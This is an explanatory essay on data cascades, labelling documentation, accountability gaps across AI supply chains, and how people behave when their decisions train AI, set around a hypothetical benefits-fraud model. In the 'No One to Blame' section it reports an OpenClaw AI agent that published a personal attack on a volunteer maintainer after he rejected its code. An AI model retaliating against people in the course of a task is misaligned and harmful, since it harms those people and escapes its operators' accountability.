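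Sambasivan and colleagues named the general problem "data cascades" in 2021. According to *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), they were describing high-stakes uses of AI in which organisations undervalue work on data and models later fail as a result. The idea helped shift researchers' attention from models to data. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of that shift, lists lower accuracy and persistent bias among the effects of cascades. As with the heart data, a cascade can also leave accuracy intact, and the usual tests then won't reveal it.

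Munir and colleagues later linked cascades to "documentation debt", the backlog of decisions that nobody wrote down. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, which draws on interviews with practitioners, extends the concern to synthetic data and to labels and judgements produced by models, where the earlier choice may not have been made by a person.

### What papers disclose about labellers

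In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much researchers write down about labelling tasks in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. They searched papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's leading conferences and one journal for terms such as "human annotation", and used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. To test the model, they had people read a separate set of 41 papers and settle their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other (79.2%).

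For each task, they calculated a "Reportage Score":

score = details reported / details that apply to the task

A paper that gives 6 of 12 relevant details scores 0.5. Details that don't apply drop out of the calculation, such as agreement between labellers when there was only one. Some details appeared far more often than others:

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
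| How researchers recruited the labellers | 90.4% |
| Labellers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Labelling guidelines that readers can obtain | 34.1% |
| Labellers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Labellers' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually learn how big a labelling task was and roughly who did it, but they can learn much less about how the labellers reached their answers. For two thirds of the tasks, readers can't check whether the instructions caused a strange pattern in the labels.

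Reporting scores had been rising since 2018. In 2022, the field introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and labelling. Scores rose slightly further that year and then grew more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect, and suggest that it may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Reporting was consistently more complete in papers that used labels to build a dataset than in papers that used people to judge a model's output.

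Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a missing detail doesn't mean the work wasn't done, since a team may train its labellers without mentioning it. They also warn that their rates may be too favourable, because their search picked out papers that emphasise human labelling. The study doesn't cover commercial vendors, who don't publish papers about each project.

### Whether to keep individual labels

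Some of these losses are easy to prevent. The vendor already has all five votes on the creased page and could deliver them instead of one label, though researchers disagree about whether it should.

People who prefer a single label per item have practical reasons. Labellers get tired and make mistakes, and combining their answers removes many of those mistakes. If each labeller is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. Most software also expects one answer per item. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for each item for the next stage of their work. Munir and colleagues report that many AI teams fear subjective judgements will introduce bias and make results hard to reproduce.

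Privacy is another reason. A labeller's votes on hate speech or political posts may reveal her own opinions, and removing her name may not hide her identity. In research that Harvey and colleagues cite, a model could predict which worker had written a given example in several widely used language datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective topics to report labellers' backgrounds, including age, gender and political orientation, but caution against collecting sensitive details when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. A vendor could also use a file of individual votes to find and punish people who often disagree.

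One argument for keeping individual labels is that disagreement can be informative. Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting silences minorities on questions such as what counts as toxic speech, where no single answer is right for everyone. They describe "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury and a model predicts its verdict from what is known about individual labellers. In one study, changing the jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. Some research reviewed by Harvey and colleagues also suggests that models that learn from disagreement can outperform those trained on cleaner data.

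Under other proposals, labellers discuss their disagreements and record their reasons. Munir and colleagues cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where labellers disagreed on up to 71% of the material and local experts needed to talk through the context. A discussion would have given the labeller who recognised rent books a chance to explain them to the other four. But discussion takes far longer than a vote, and a confident labeller may talk the others into a mistake.

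A vendor could deliver the vote count for each page instead of a single label. The benefits office could then treat a 3 to 2 page with more caution than a 5 to 0 page, and the count would reveal little about any labeller. But it wouldn't show that the same person was outvoted on every rent book. Finding that requires each labeller's votes, recorded under a consistent code. The vendor could keep those records itself and analyse them when a client finds a strange pattern. Comparing groups of labellers would also require personal information about them. The case for collecting it is stronger for hate speech than for sorting payslips, because a labeller's background is more likely to affect how they judge hate speech.

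## Who answers for a decision when nobody sees the whole chain

Suppose the man with the creased tenancy agreement loses a month's benefit while investigators look into his claim and find nothing wrong. He appeals to a tribunal, which has to decide whose conduct to examine. An officer accepted the flag on his claim, but the old model would have scored the claim at 0.66, below the threshold of 0.7, and the new one scored it at 0.74. Three groups of people caused the rise without meaning to. Labellers added 0.03 by routinely marking creased pages "inconsistent", earlier officers added 0.03 by accepting flags on such claims, and the data team added 0.02 through its deletions.

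A common test of whether somebody caused a harm is to ask whether it would have happened without them. If the three effects simply add up, the test gives these results:

| Choices undone | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | Yes |
| Labellers' | 0.71 | Yes |
| Earlier officers' | 0.71 | Yes |
| Data team's | 0.72 | Yes |
| All three | 0.66 | No |

Each group can truthfully say that the office would have flagged the claim even if that group had chosen differently, but the office would not have flagged it if any two groups had done so.

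### Many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied it to software. She argued that when many people contribute to a mishap, its most obvious and immediate cause may be far from where people made the important decisions. At the tribunal, the obvious cause is the officer who accepted the flag. Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability in computing: people excuse bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

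*The problem of many hands*, an Oxford University Press teaching text on engineering ethics, describes a gap between a group's responsibility and that of its members. It can be reasonable to hold a team jointly responsible even when nobody can say what each member is responsible for. Exact figures like those in the table wouldn't close the gap, because a 0.03 increase in a score doesn't measure anyone's fault.

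Inside one organisation, a manager can at least work on the problem. The head of the benefits office can read the logs, question the officers and the data team, and order the team to restore the files it deleted. She can also answer to the tribunal on everyone's behalf.

### The accountability horizon

She has no such authority over the software company, the labelling vendor or the platform. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this is now the usual situation. Discussions of the problem of many hands mostly concern people within one organisation, but several organisations often produce an automated decision together, and each keeps control of the part it supplies. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those organisations deal with in turn. The limit of this knowledge is called the accountability horizon.

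The chain in the example runs from claimant to benefits office, software company, vendor, platform and labeller. If everyone can see two steps in each direction, nobody can see the whole chain. The office can see only as far as the vendor, and the labeller can see only the platform and the vendor. The software company can see everyone except the labeller, and the vendor can see everyone except the claimant. If everyone can see only one step, the vendor doesn't know that a benefits office is involved.

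An organisation can know who else was involved in a decision without knowing what they did. The office might know which vendor sorted the documents but not how it combined five labellers' votes. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a useful risk assessment requires knowing both how a system was built and where it is used, and often no organisation knows both. A company that doesn't know who might ask it to explain its work also can't tell which records to keep, so the vendor has little reason to save individual votes for a tribunal it doesn't know about.

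A large provider of AI services depends much less on any one customer than the customer depends on it, so it can impose a standard contract that disclaims liability and lets it change or withdraw the service. The chain of companies may also differ from case to case. For example, one company's software might detect faces in a video and send only the frames that contain them to a second company for identification. An investigator would first have to work out which companies had handled a particular case.

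### Where developers think responsibility lies

People who know they are part of a chain may still hold someone else in it responsible. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, universities and open-source projects. Interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm but saw preventing it as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

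Their reasons depended on their place in the chain. Those who made general-purpose tools thought their tools had too many different uses to worry about each one. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain had built translation demos from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software, and thought the client who deployed the finished service was ultimately responsible for any bias. Nearer the users, a technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to defence clients worried that faults would damage the company's reputation. He was also relieved that programme managers kept him out of conversations with customers.

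Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but encourages developers to treat the effects of other people's parts as outside their job. Widder and Nafus call the resulting ignorance socially organised, because the same engineers could recognise harms once they stepped outside their professional role. The researchers recruited participants partly through contacts and referrals, and 26 of the 27 were men. The interviews are good evidence of how developers reason, but can't show how often this reasoning leads to harm.

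Companies make similar arguments. Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, recall that Nike at first disavowed working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2023, when criticized over Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to filter traumatic content, OpenAI responded in part that a subcontractor managed their pay and mental health support. Widder and Wong use the term "ethical debt" for flaws that people early in a chain leave for others. Developers further down often felt unable to fix them. The missing category for creased but readable pages is one such debt, left to the officer reviewing the man's claim.

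### The argument from foresight

The case for excusing officers and labellers has four steps:

1. People answer for effects that they could reasonably have foreseen.
2. Operators and labellers often couldn't have foreseen how their choices would affect later cases.
3. They therefore don't answer for those effects.
4. Someone else must answer for them, or nobody does.

The idea that responsibility requires awareness goes back at least to Aristotle, who, as Oxford University Press summarises him, held that people are responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. There is good evidence for step 2 of the argument in particular cases, such as that of the Appen transcribers who couldn't find out whether an army had bought their work. But the argument excuses people only for effects on later cases. An officer who accepts a flag without opening the file still answers for what happens to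 that claimant, because she knows what accepting it does.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is a person's own fault. If the office's training had explained that officers' decisions become training data, an officer who skipped the session couldn't plead ignorance. We can judge whether somebody should have known by asking whether they had a reason to inquire and whether inquiring would have worked. A labeller who sees only a project nickname and one page at a time has no reason to inquire and wouldn't get an answer. The same is true of caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool, at least as far as outsiders can tell, if nothing in their guides mentions a later use for their explanations. The managers who bought the fraud model had an obvious reason to ask what "inconsistent" meant, and they could have made the purchase depend on getting an answer. Judging ignorance this way therefore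 tends to shift responsibility towards the people who commission and buy systems. It doesn't help assign responsibility when everyone asked sensible questions and the vendor honestly didn't know the answers.

Duties attached to a role don't depend on foreseeing a particular harm. The data team, for example, must find out what its labels mean before it trains a model on them. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, proposes mapping such responsibilities so that organisations can assign them while a system is still in development. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes responsibility for doing a task from accountability for making sure that somebody does it properly, based on a review of how people use the two terms. A manager can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability, so if the head of the office gives the data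 team the job of checking labels, she must still answer for whether anyone checked them.

Role duties leave gaps wherever nobody has defined a role. In the benefits office, officers answer for their decisions on claims and the data team answers for the model's accuracy. Neither answers for the rule that turns rejected flags into "not fraud" labels, and an office could go for years without assigning anyone to check whether that rule makes sense. Adensamer and colleagues call such a gap a "responsibility vacuum". They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop a prototype digital tool that helps employers find these gaps before they introduce a system.

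Liability without fault drops the first step of the argument. Under strict liability, the office would compensate anyone it wrongly investigated because of its system, even if nobody could have predicted the error. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discusses several versions in its review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper. Enterprise liability makes a business bear the losses that its activities cause. Joint and several liability lets an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who must then divide the cost among themselves. The man could claim against the office without knowing about the vendor.

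This ensures that somebody pays and gives the office a financial reason to reduce errors. But compensation alone doesn't explain the error. The office could pay the man and keep using a model that treats creased pages as suspicious, especially if few claimants know enough to sue. This approach would also depart from much existing law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's legal responsibility for their agents or machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took.

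So the argument excuses most officers and labellers for later effects, but it doesn't show that nobody is answerable. The people with the authority to ask questions, assign duties or pay compensation can still do so.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often lands on someone with little authority. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator is the nearest person to blame, despite having had only limited control over it, and blaming the operator protects the technology.

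One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse.

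Newspapers were blaming "human error" within two weeks. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but its report also said that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she argues that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from the engineers who designed the control room, the managers who had ignored recurring faults and cut corners on testing, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance.

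The officer who accepted the flag on the man's claim is in a similar position. Her screen showed that the system had categorised a document as "inconsistent", but not how many labellers had disagreed. If the tribunal asks who sent the claim to investigators, the office can give her name. Adensamer and colleagues observe that employees who use such systems usually remain responsible for their decisions but rarely have a say in whether or how the organisation adopts the software. Their employers may also expect them to decide faster than before.

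An article on AIhub, a site about AI research, adds that these workers take the blame when systems fail and also do the unseen work that prevents failures, for which the software gets the credit. Officers who catch mistaken flags spare claimants needless investigations. A manager who then sees few complaints may conclude that the model is accurate and give officers less time for each claim.

Elish chose well-known accidents to develop the concept, so her cases don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The cases also involve pilots, plant operators and drivers, whom investigators could easily identify. Labellers are much harder to find, which for now protects them from blame.

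### Visibility and blame

Better records could take that protection away. Suppose the office installs software that traces a score back to individual labels. When the tribunal asks about the creased page, the software returns the code of the labeller who marked it "inconsistent". She followed the only instructions she had, but the vendor can now identify and dismiss her. Telling officers about the effects of their choices creates a similar risk. If the office sends them a monthly summary, its lawyers can later argue that the officers knew about those effects.

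The objection is that visibility may shift blame from powerful people whom nobody questioned to weaker people whom the records identify. This is serious because the argument from foresight seems to invite that shift. If ignorance excuses officers, information would appear to remove the excuse.

Fraser and Suzor, cited by Reed and colleagues, argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. An officer might learn that her team's acceptances have raised the scores of people with cash incomes. That knowledge doesn't make her responsible for the model if she can't change the labels, the threshold or the retraining schedule. At most, it gives her a duty to do what she can, which is to decide her own cases carefully and report the problem. Once she reports it, the head of the office has both the knowledge and the authority to act.

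This principle is sound, but it protects people only if the tribunal and the employer apply it. They would need to know what each person could change and what each had been told. A record that names the labeller but not the person who wrote her instructions would mislead them. Control also comes in degrees. An experienced officer on the committee that sets the threshold has more to answer for than a new officer who only reviews flags, even if both receive the same monthly summary.

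### Claims that accountability is impossible

In recent work, researchers disagree about whether better arrangements could solve these problems. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that because people build AI supply chains, they can design them to handle failures. The researchers grouped participants in these chains by role, using existing datasets and information about companies, then worked through a healthcare example in three imaginary markets. The analysis shows how market power could help or hinder people seeking redress, but doesn't measure how often they get it.

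Three of their four kinds of redress would help the man himself. Recourse would stop the investigation, repair would pay his missing benefit, and reparation would compensate him for any further losses. The office could do all of this without knowing whose choices raised his score. Prevention, the fourth kind, would protect the next claimant, but somebody would first have to discover the problem with creased pages. Hopkins and colleagues explain that this is hard to do from a system's outputs alone because different inputs can produce the same output. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.74 whether it came from a creased page or a recent change of address.

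Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, because nobody in them can serve as the accountable party. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

They developed the idea in three stages. A database search returned 472 publications, and they analysed 15 after screening these and following up citations. They then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had collected for a wider project on accountability. From these sources they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question. One is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. Another is whether the accountability arrangements will survive as the system changes or passes to new staff.

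Finally, Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. After a volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The team found 17 of the 20 conditions. They acknowledge that the number may be high partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system. One team member coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the coding in regular meetings.

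The detailed argument is more moderate than the claim about effort suggests. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. At one end, an organisation can fix the problem with existing measures, such as giving staff clear responsibilities. Most conditions lie in the middle, where accountability would require new rules, different liability or a change in commercial incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, as when people try to hold the software itself accountable, although it can't experience punishment or remorse. The benefits office doesn't need to hold its software accountable. Its internal confusion belongs at the easy end, and its dealings with the vendor probably belong in the middle. There was a person behind OpenClaw's agent too, although that person was hard to find.

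### Holding the deploying organisation responsible

A simpler answer is that the organisation using a system can always be held responsible for it. The benefits office chose the software, set the threshold and decided the man's claim. It gains from faster processing, and it could have refused to buy a model whose labels nobody could explain. Claimants also know where to find it. If the office could pass responsibility to the vendor, and the vendor to the platform, each extra subcontractor would make redress harder to get.

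Reed and colleagues support much of this view. In research funded by Microsoft, they examined UK rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and the EU's AI Act. They see no change in who is responsible when an AI system only analyses information and presents it to a person who decides. Staff may start to approve its suggestions automatically, but the organisation has to prevent that through training and its own procedures.

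Reed and colleagues are less confident about systems that act without approval, because regulation assumes that organisations can foresee and control the risks they create. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or not know about it, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, while making its suppliers answer for the risks they help create.

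Cobbe and colleagues warn against holding the wrong organisation responsible. If the law makes a customer vouch for how its supplier trained a model, and the customer cannot check, it may pretend that it can. The supplier, which could have fixed the problem, faces no pressure to do so. Jotwell's review likewise concludes that focusing on a single organisation will probably be inadequate and unfair unless the rules account for how the others contribute.

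The two sides partly disagree because accountability involves several tasks. The office can accept the tribunal's judgement, restore the man's benefit and compensate him, even if it knows nothing about labellers. But it needs information from the software company and the vendor to explain why his score rose. Holding the office responsible gives it a reason to get that information, but it must secure the right to it before signing the contract. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether labellers received a fair wage. A benefits office could also ask what each category means and what the rules are for deleting pages. Governments buy enough software to insist on answers, but a small charity using the same product probably couldn't.

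## What people do when told that their choices train a system

If the benefits office told its officers that their decisions train next year's model, they might decide differently. One officer might read each file more carefully. Another might think the model too harsh on people with cash incomes and reject flags she would otherwise accept, to make it more lenient. A third might feel so uneasy about affecting strangers that he accepts every flag and leaves the matter to the investigators. Researchers have tested how people behave when they know their choices train a system, mostly in online games played for small sums of money.

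### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often give up money by rejecting offers they consider unfair. The researchers told only some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. Those participants changed their answers to teach the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they stood to benefit.

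The team had described two such experiments a year earlier, and these may be among the five. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 217 people for the first experiment and 339 for the second. Each participant responded to 24 offers, half from another person and half from an AI. An offer gave the participant between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed $1 to $3 as unfair. Participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round.

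In the first experiment, the training group expected to face the AI in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but accepted fair ones about as often. They may have wanted better offers for themselves later. So in the second experiment, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face the AI themselves.

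The paper shows acceptance rates in charts, but its test statistics (*t*) and group sizes (*n*) give a rough size for each effect:

difference in standard deviations ≈ *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

| Who would face the AI | *t* | Training group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 2.62 | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| The participant (second experiment) | 4.67 | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
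| Other people (second experiment) | 4.99 | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair, apparently because they rejected more $4 offers. So training an AI may have made people stricter about what counted as fair.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer lost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round, or less than a cent on average. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a press release about the later paper, puts the cost of fairness at "a few bucks", which is far more than anyone lost in the 2023 experiments. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept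 more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if fairness cost more.

The change also lasted beyond the training. In the 2024 paper, the researchers invited participants to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept to their new behaviour. The researchers concluded that it had become a habit, though some people may have just repeated answers they remembered. If officers react the same way, they might not go back to deciding as before when their office drops a training scheme it had announced.

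### What the participants were thinking

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool told the university that people may not have felt a strong duty to make AI more ethical, and that the experiment may have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

People may also have behaved differently because the webcam picture made them feel watched. Observation can change decisions even when nobody mentions training. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers told some participants that a member of the team would review how they used an AI's advice. When the advice differed from their first answer, these participants followed it 6.9 percentage points less often than the control group, who followed it 79% of the time. They also got fewer answers right, although their pay depended only on accuracy. An officer told that her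 decisions train a model may likewise assume that somebody will review them, and try to appear independent.

A follow-up, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), tested whether people plan ahead when they train an AI. The AI was learning to answer proposals, and some participants expected to make proposals to it in the next session. They would have earned the most by accepting every low offer, because they would be paid now and the AI would learn to accept low offers from them later. Instead, they rejected unfair offers. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

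People may try to influence a system without working out what it will learn. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers never explained how the AI would use the answers, and they expect people would adapt if they knew. An officer who learns only that her decisions "train the model" may not realise that the office records every rejected flag as "not fraud".

### When people know and change nothing

Other experiments found that people can ignore their influence on strangers even when they know about it. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used a game in which one player, the dictator, divides money and the other has no say. Each dictator chose 30 times between two ways to divide it. An algorithm learned from those choices and made a 31st on the dictator's behalf, with real money at stake.

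All the dictators knew that they were training an algorithm. The researchers told some of them that their choices would also train it to decide for a future pair of players, but this did not make them more generous, even when their own later earnings were linked to those of the future pair. Dictators became fairer only when there was also a 50% chance that they would swap their later earnings with the other player, so that they might suffer from their own selfishness.

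In the ultimatum game, participants received the unfair offers and could punish whoever made them while also training the AI. Dictators profited from being unfair. A benefits officer is in neither position, since she doesn't gain or lose money on a claim. She is also unlikely to claim benefits from her own office, so the risk that changed the dictators' behaviour hardly applies to her.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval also varied how much each person contributed to the training data. Some dictators supplied all the data, some shared the task with one other person, and some were one of 100 contributors. Those who shared the task, even with only one other person, behaved more selfishly than those who trained the algorithm alone.

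A dictator who supplies 1% of the data has less influence on the algorithm's later payment to him, so he might take more money now to compensate. To test this, the researchers had each dictator in another group train an algorithm alone for a different pair of players. These dictators could gain nothing from the algorithm's decision, yet they were about as generous as those training one for themselves. The researchers concluded that people became more selfish because they felt less responsible.

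A single decision by an operator usually makes almost no difference to the system, and an officer who learns this might take less care over each file. Telling her the combined effect of her team's decisions would give her a larger figure, but she would still share the responsibility with her colleagues.

### Feedback and trust

Officers who know that a model learns from them may also change their opinion of it, and then check its flags more or less closely. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 107 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reviewed 90 images in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand so that 80% of the images were right in each of three rounds.

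Some workers only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told some members of each group that the system would update from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds for a fake update. They told the rest that the answers were for quality control.

The story about updating did not significantly affect workers' trust or their estimates of the system's accuracy. It may not have been very convincing. When the researchers asked those who had heard it whether the system used their feedback correctly, the average answer was 4.71 on a scale of 1 to 7, only slightly above neutral.

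Correcting the boxes seemed to matter more. Workers who corrected them had a more negative view of how the system had changed over the three rounds. The paper's introduction also says they trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, but the results section reports neither difference as statistically significant. An earlier study by the team found both effects, but the new experiment reuses some of the earlier data, so it isn't an independent check.

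The other two experiments used software that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could change the list of words. Changing it had no effect on their trust in the software or on how accurate they thought it was.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference lies in how subjective the task is. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so people who correct boxes spend their time on obvious mistakes and remember them. Which words best reveal a passage's topic is partly a matter of opinion, and people changing the list may feel more like they are teaching the software to think as they do. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, one used text instead of images, and its errors were less obvious. A stronger test would vary only how subjective the task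 is.

In both kinds of task, people saw trends that weren't there. Estimates of accuracy fell over the three rounds of images, while people reviewing the textbook passages thought the software had improved. An officer's feeling that the model is learning from her is therefore weak evidence that it is, and that feeling may lead her to check its flags less carefully. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite research on human teams, which found that people lose trust when someone asks for their opinion and then ignores it. If an office invites officers to "help improve the model" but never retrains it, they could come to distrust its flags more than before.

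### Asking labellers to reflect on themselves

In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues asked labellers to consider how their backgrounds influenced their labels. Thirty Prolific workers judged the fairness of short texts, in a task modelled on those developers use to teach language models human values. The workers first described their social identities. Then, for each judgement, they noted which parts of their background felt relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and wrote a short explanation.

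The researchers report that labellers deliberated more slowly, tried to see the texts from other people's perspectives and acknowledged the limits of what they knew. The exercise also led some labellers to change their views. But it was emotionally demanding, because explaining a judgement about fairness can mean revealing painful experiences to a stranger. Two rounds of judgements took 32 minutes on average, which cost about £4.80 per labeller at the study's rate of £9 an hour.

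Labellers' accounts of themselves varied widely, but a qualitative study of 30 people can't show which kinds of people engage more, withdraw or revise their judgements. Only five took part in the optional interviews, and those who found the exercise distressing may have been the least likely to volunteer. A revised judgement also isn't always better. The labeller who recognised rent books might have abandoned a correct answer if the exercise had made her doubt that her upbringing was relevant.

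### Care, strategy and discomfort

More care, strategic answers and discomfort would each affect the benefits office's data differently. Take the 500 flagged claims from people with cash incomes, of which 150 are fraudulent. Officers used to accept 80% of these flags, choosing at random, and the data team recorded every rejected claim as "not fraud". Suppose the office now tells them that their decisions train the model:

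| Officers' response | Flags accepted | Frauds found | Recorded fraud rate | Honest claimants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 120 | 24% | 280 |
| They read files more carefully | 400 | 140 | 28% | 260 |
| They reject more flags, to make the model lenient | 300 | 90 | 18% | 210 |
| They accept every flag, to avoid deciding | 500 | 150 | 30% | 350 |

More care brings the recorded rate closer to the true 30% and spares 20 honest claimants an investigation. The strategic officers spare 70, but their decisions train the model to treat fraud as much rarer than it is. Officers who accept everything produce perfect records but put 70 more honest claimants under investigation. An office that judged its announcement only by the quality of its training data would prefer this last group, even though they have stopped using their own judgment.

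Whether strategic answers distort the data depends on what the data should represent. If a developer wants to predict which offers people accept, the data will be misleading when participants reject more offers than they normally would. But those answers may be a better guide than ordinary behaviour if the developer wants to know what offers people think an AI should make. A fraud label is supposed to record a fact, so officers who change it to influence the model make the data less accurate, even if they are right that the model is too harsh. They would do better to report the problem to whoever sets the threshold.

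People may also have worse aims than fairness when they train a system. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's users were anonymous and risked nothing, unlike an officer whose name is on every decision.

Labellers who feel uneasy can sometimes leave, as Kauffman did. If they do, the requester gets labels only from people who approve of the purpose, haven't thought about it or need the money.

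### From online games to real cases

None of these experiments involved caseworkers or clinicians deciding real cases. They show that people sometimes change their answers when they know that a system will learn from them, and that it matters exactly what people know. We can't predict from them how much an officer's decisions would change, or even whether she would become more lenient or more severe.

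A caseworker follows legal rules, answers to a manager and may have to defend her decision at an appeal, so she has less room for strategic answers than someone playing a game. But she also makes similar decisions for years and cares about some of the results, so she has more reason and more time to learn how to influence a model than the participants in Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments, who spent six minutes on the task. Clinicians have professional duties to the patient in front of them, which could outweigh any wish to teach the software. Tax auditors who knew a model's risk indicators might distort their investigations without meaning to influence the model.

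The experiments are more informative about paid labellers, since platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk also recruit people for labelling work. But a labeller who depends on the income may be less willing to lose pay for fairness than a participant risking a few cents.

An agency could get better evidence by telling a random half of its officers exactly how it reuses their decisions and telling the rest nothing new. If the informed officers then rejected more flags, the agency couldn't tell from the rejections alone whether they were being careful or strategic. It would also need to investigate a random sample of the claims whose flags each group rejected, to see which group had missed more fraud.

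## Tools that trace a later decision back to a data choice

The benefits office has to find out what difference its officers' decisions made before it can tell them. Suppose it wants to know why the new model scored the man's claim at 0.74 when the old one would have given 0.66. Its analysts could go through records of how the data team built the model, or estimate mathematically how much each training record affected the score. The office could also replace the model with software that looks up past decisions, so that anyone can see which ones it used.

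### Decision provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and which systems used it. Scientists keep such records so that others can repeat their work. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed keeping them for automated decisions too. The records would follow data from one system to the next and include what staff did along the way. An investigator could work back from a decision through everything that fed into it, or forward from a faulty input to the decisions it affected, which is the direction officers and labellers need.

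Programmers can instruct each application what to record, which Singh, Cobbe and Norval call disclosed provenance. This method captures only what the programmers thought to include. The benefits office's log, for example, has no field for landlords. With observed provenance, the operating system records the data that pass between applications. This misses less, but the records can become enormous. Neither method captures what an employee was thinking, so somebody has to ask her to write it down.

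Such records are harder to keep across several organisations. The software company, the vendor and the platform would have to describe their data in compatible ways, perhaps using W3C PROV, a standard for provenance records. They would also have to agree how long to keep the records and who may see them. A company may be tempted to leave out whatever could make it liable, though good records can also clear it of blame. Singh, Cobbe and Norval proposed decision provenance as a research direction and did not test a working system.

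### Reviewable decision-making and datasheets

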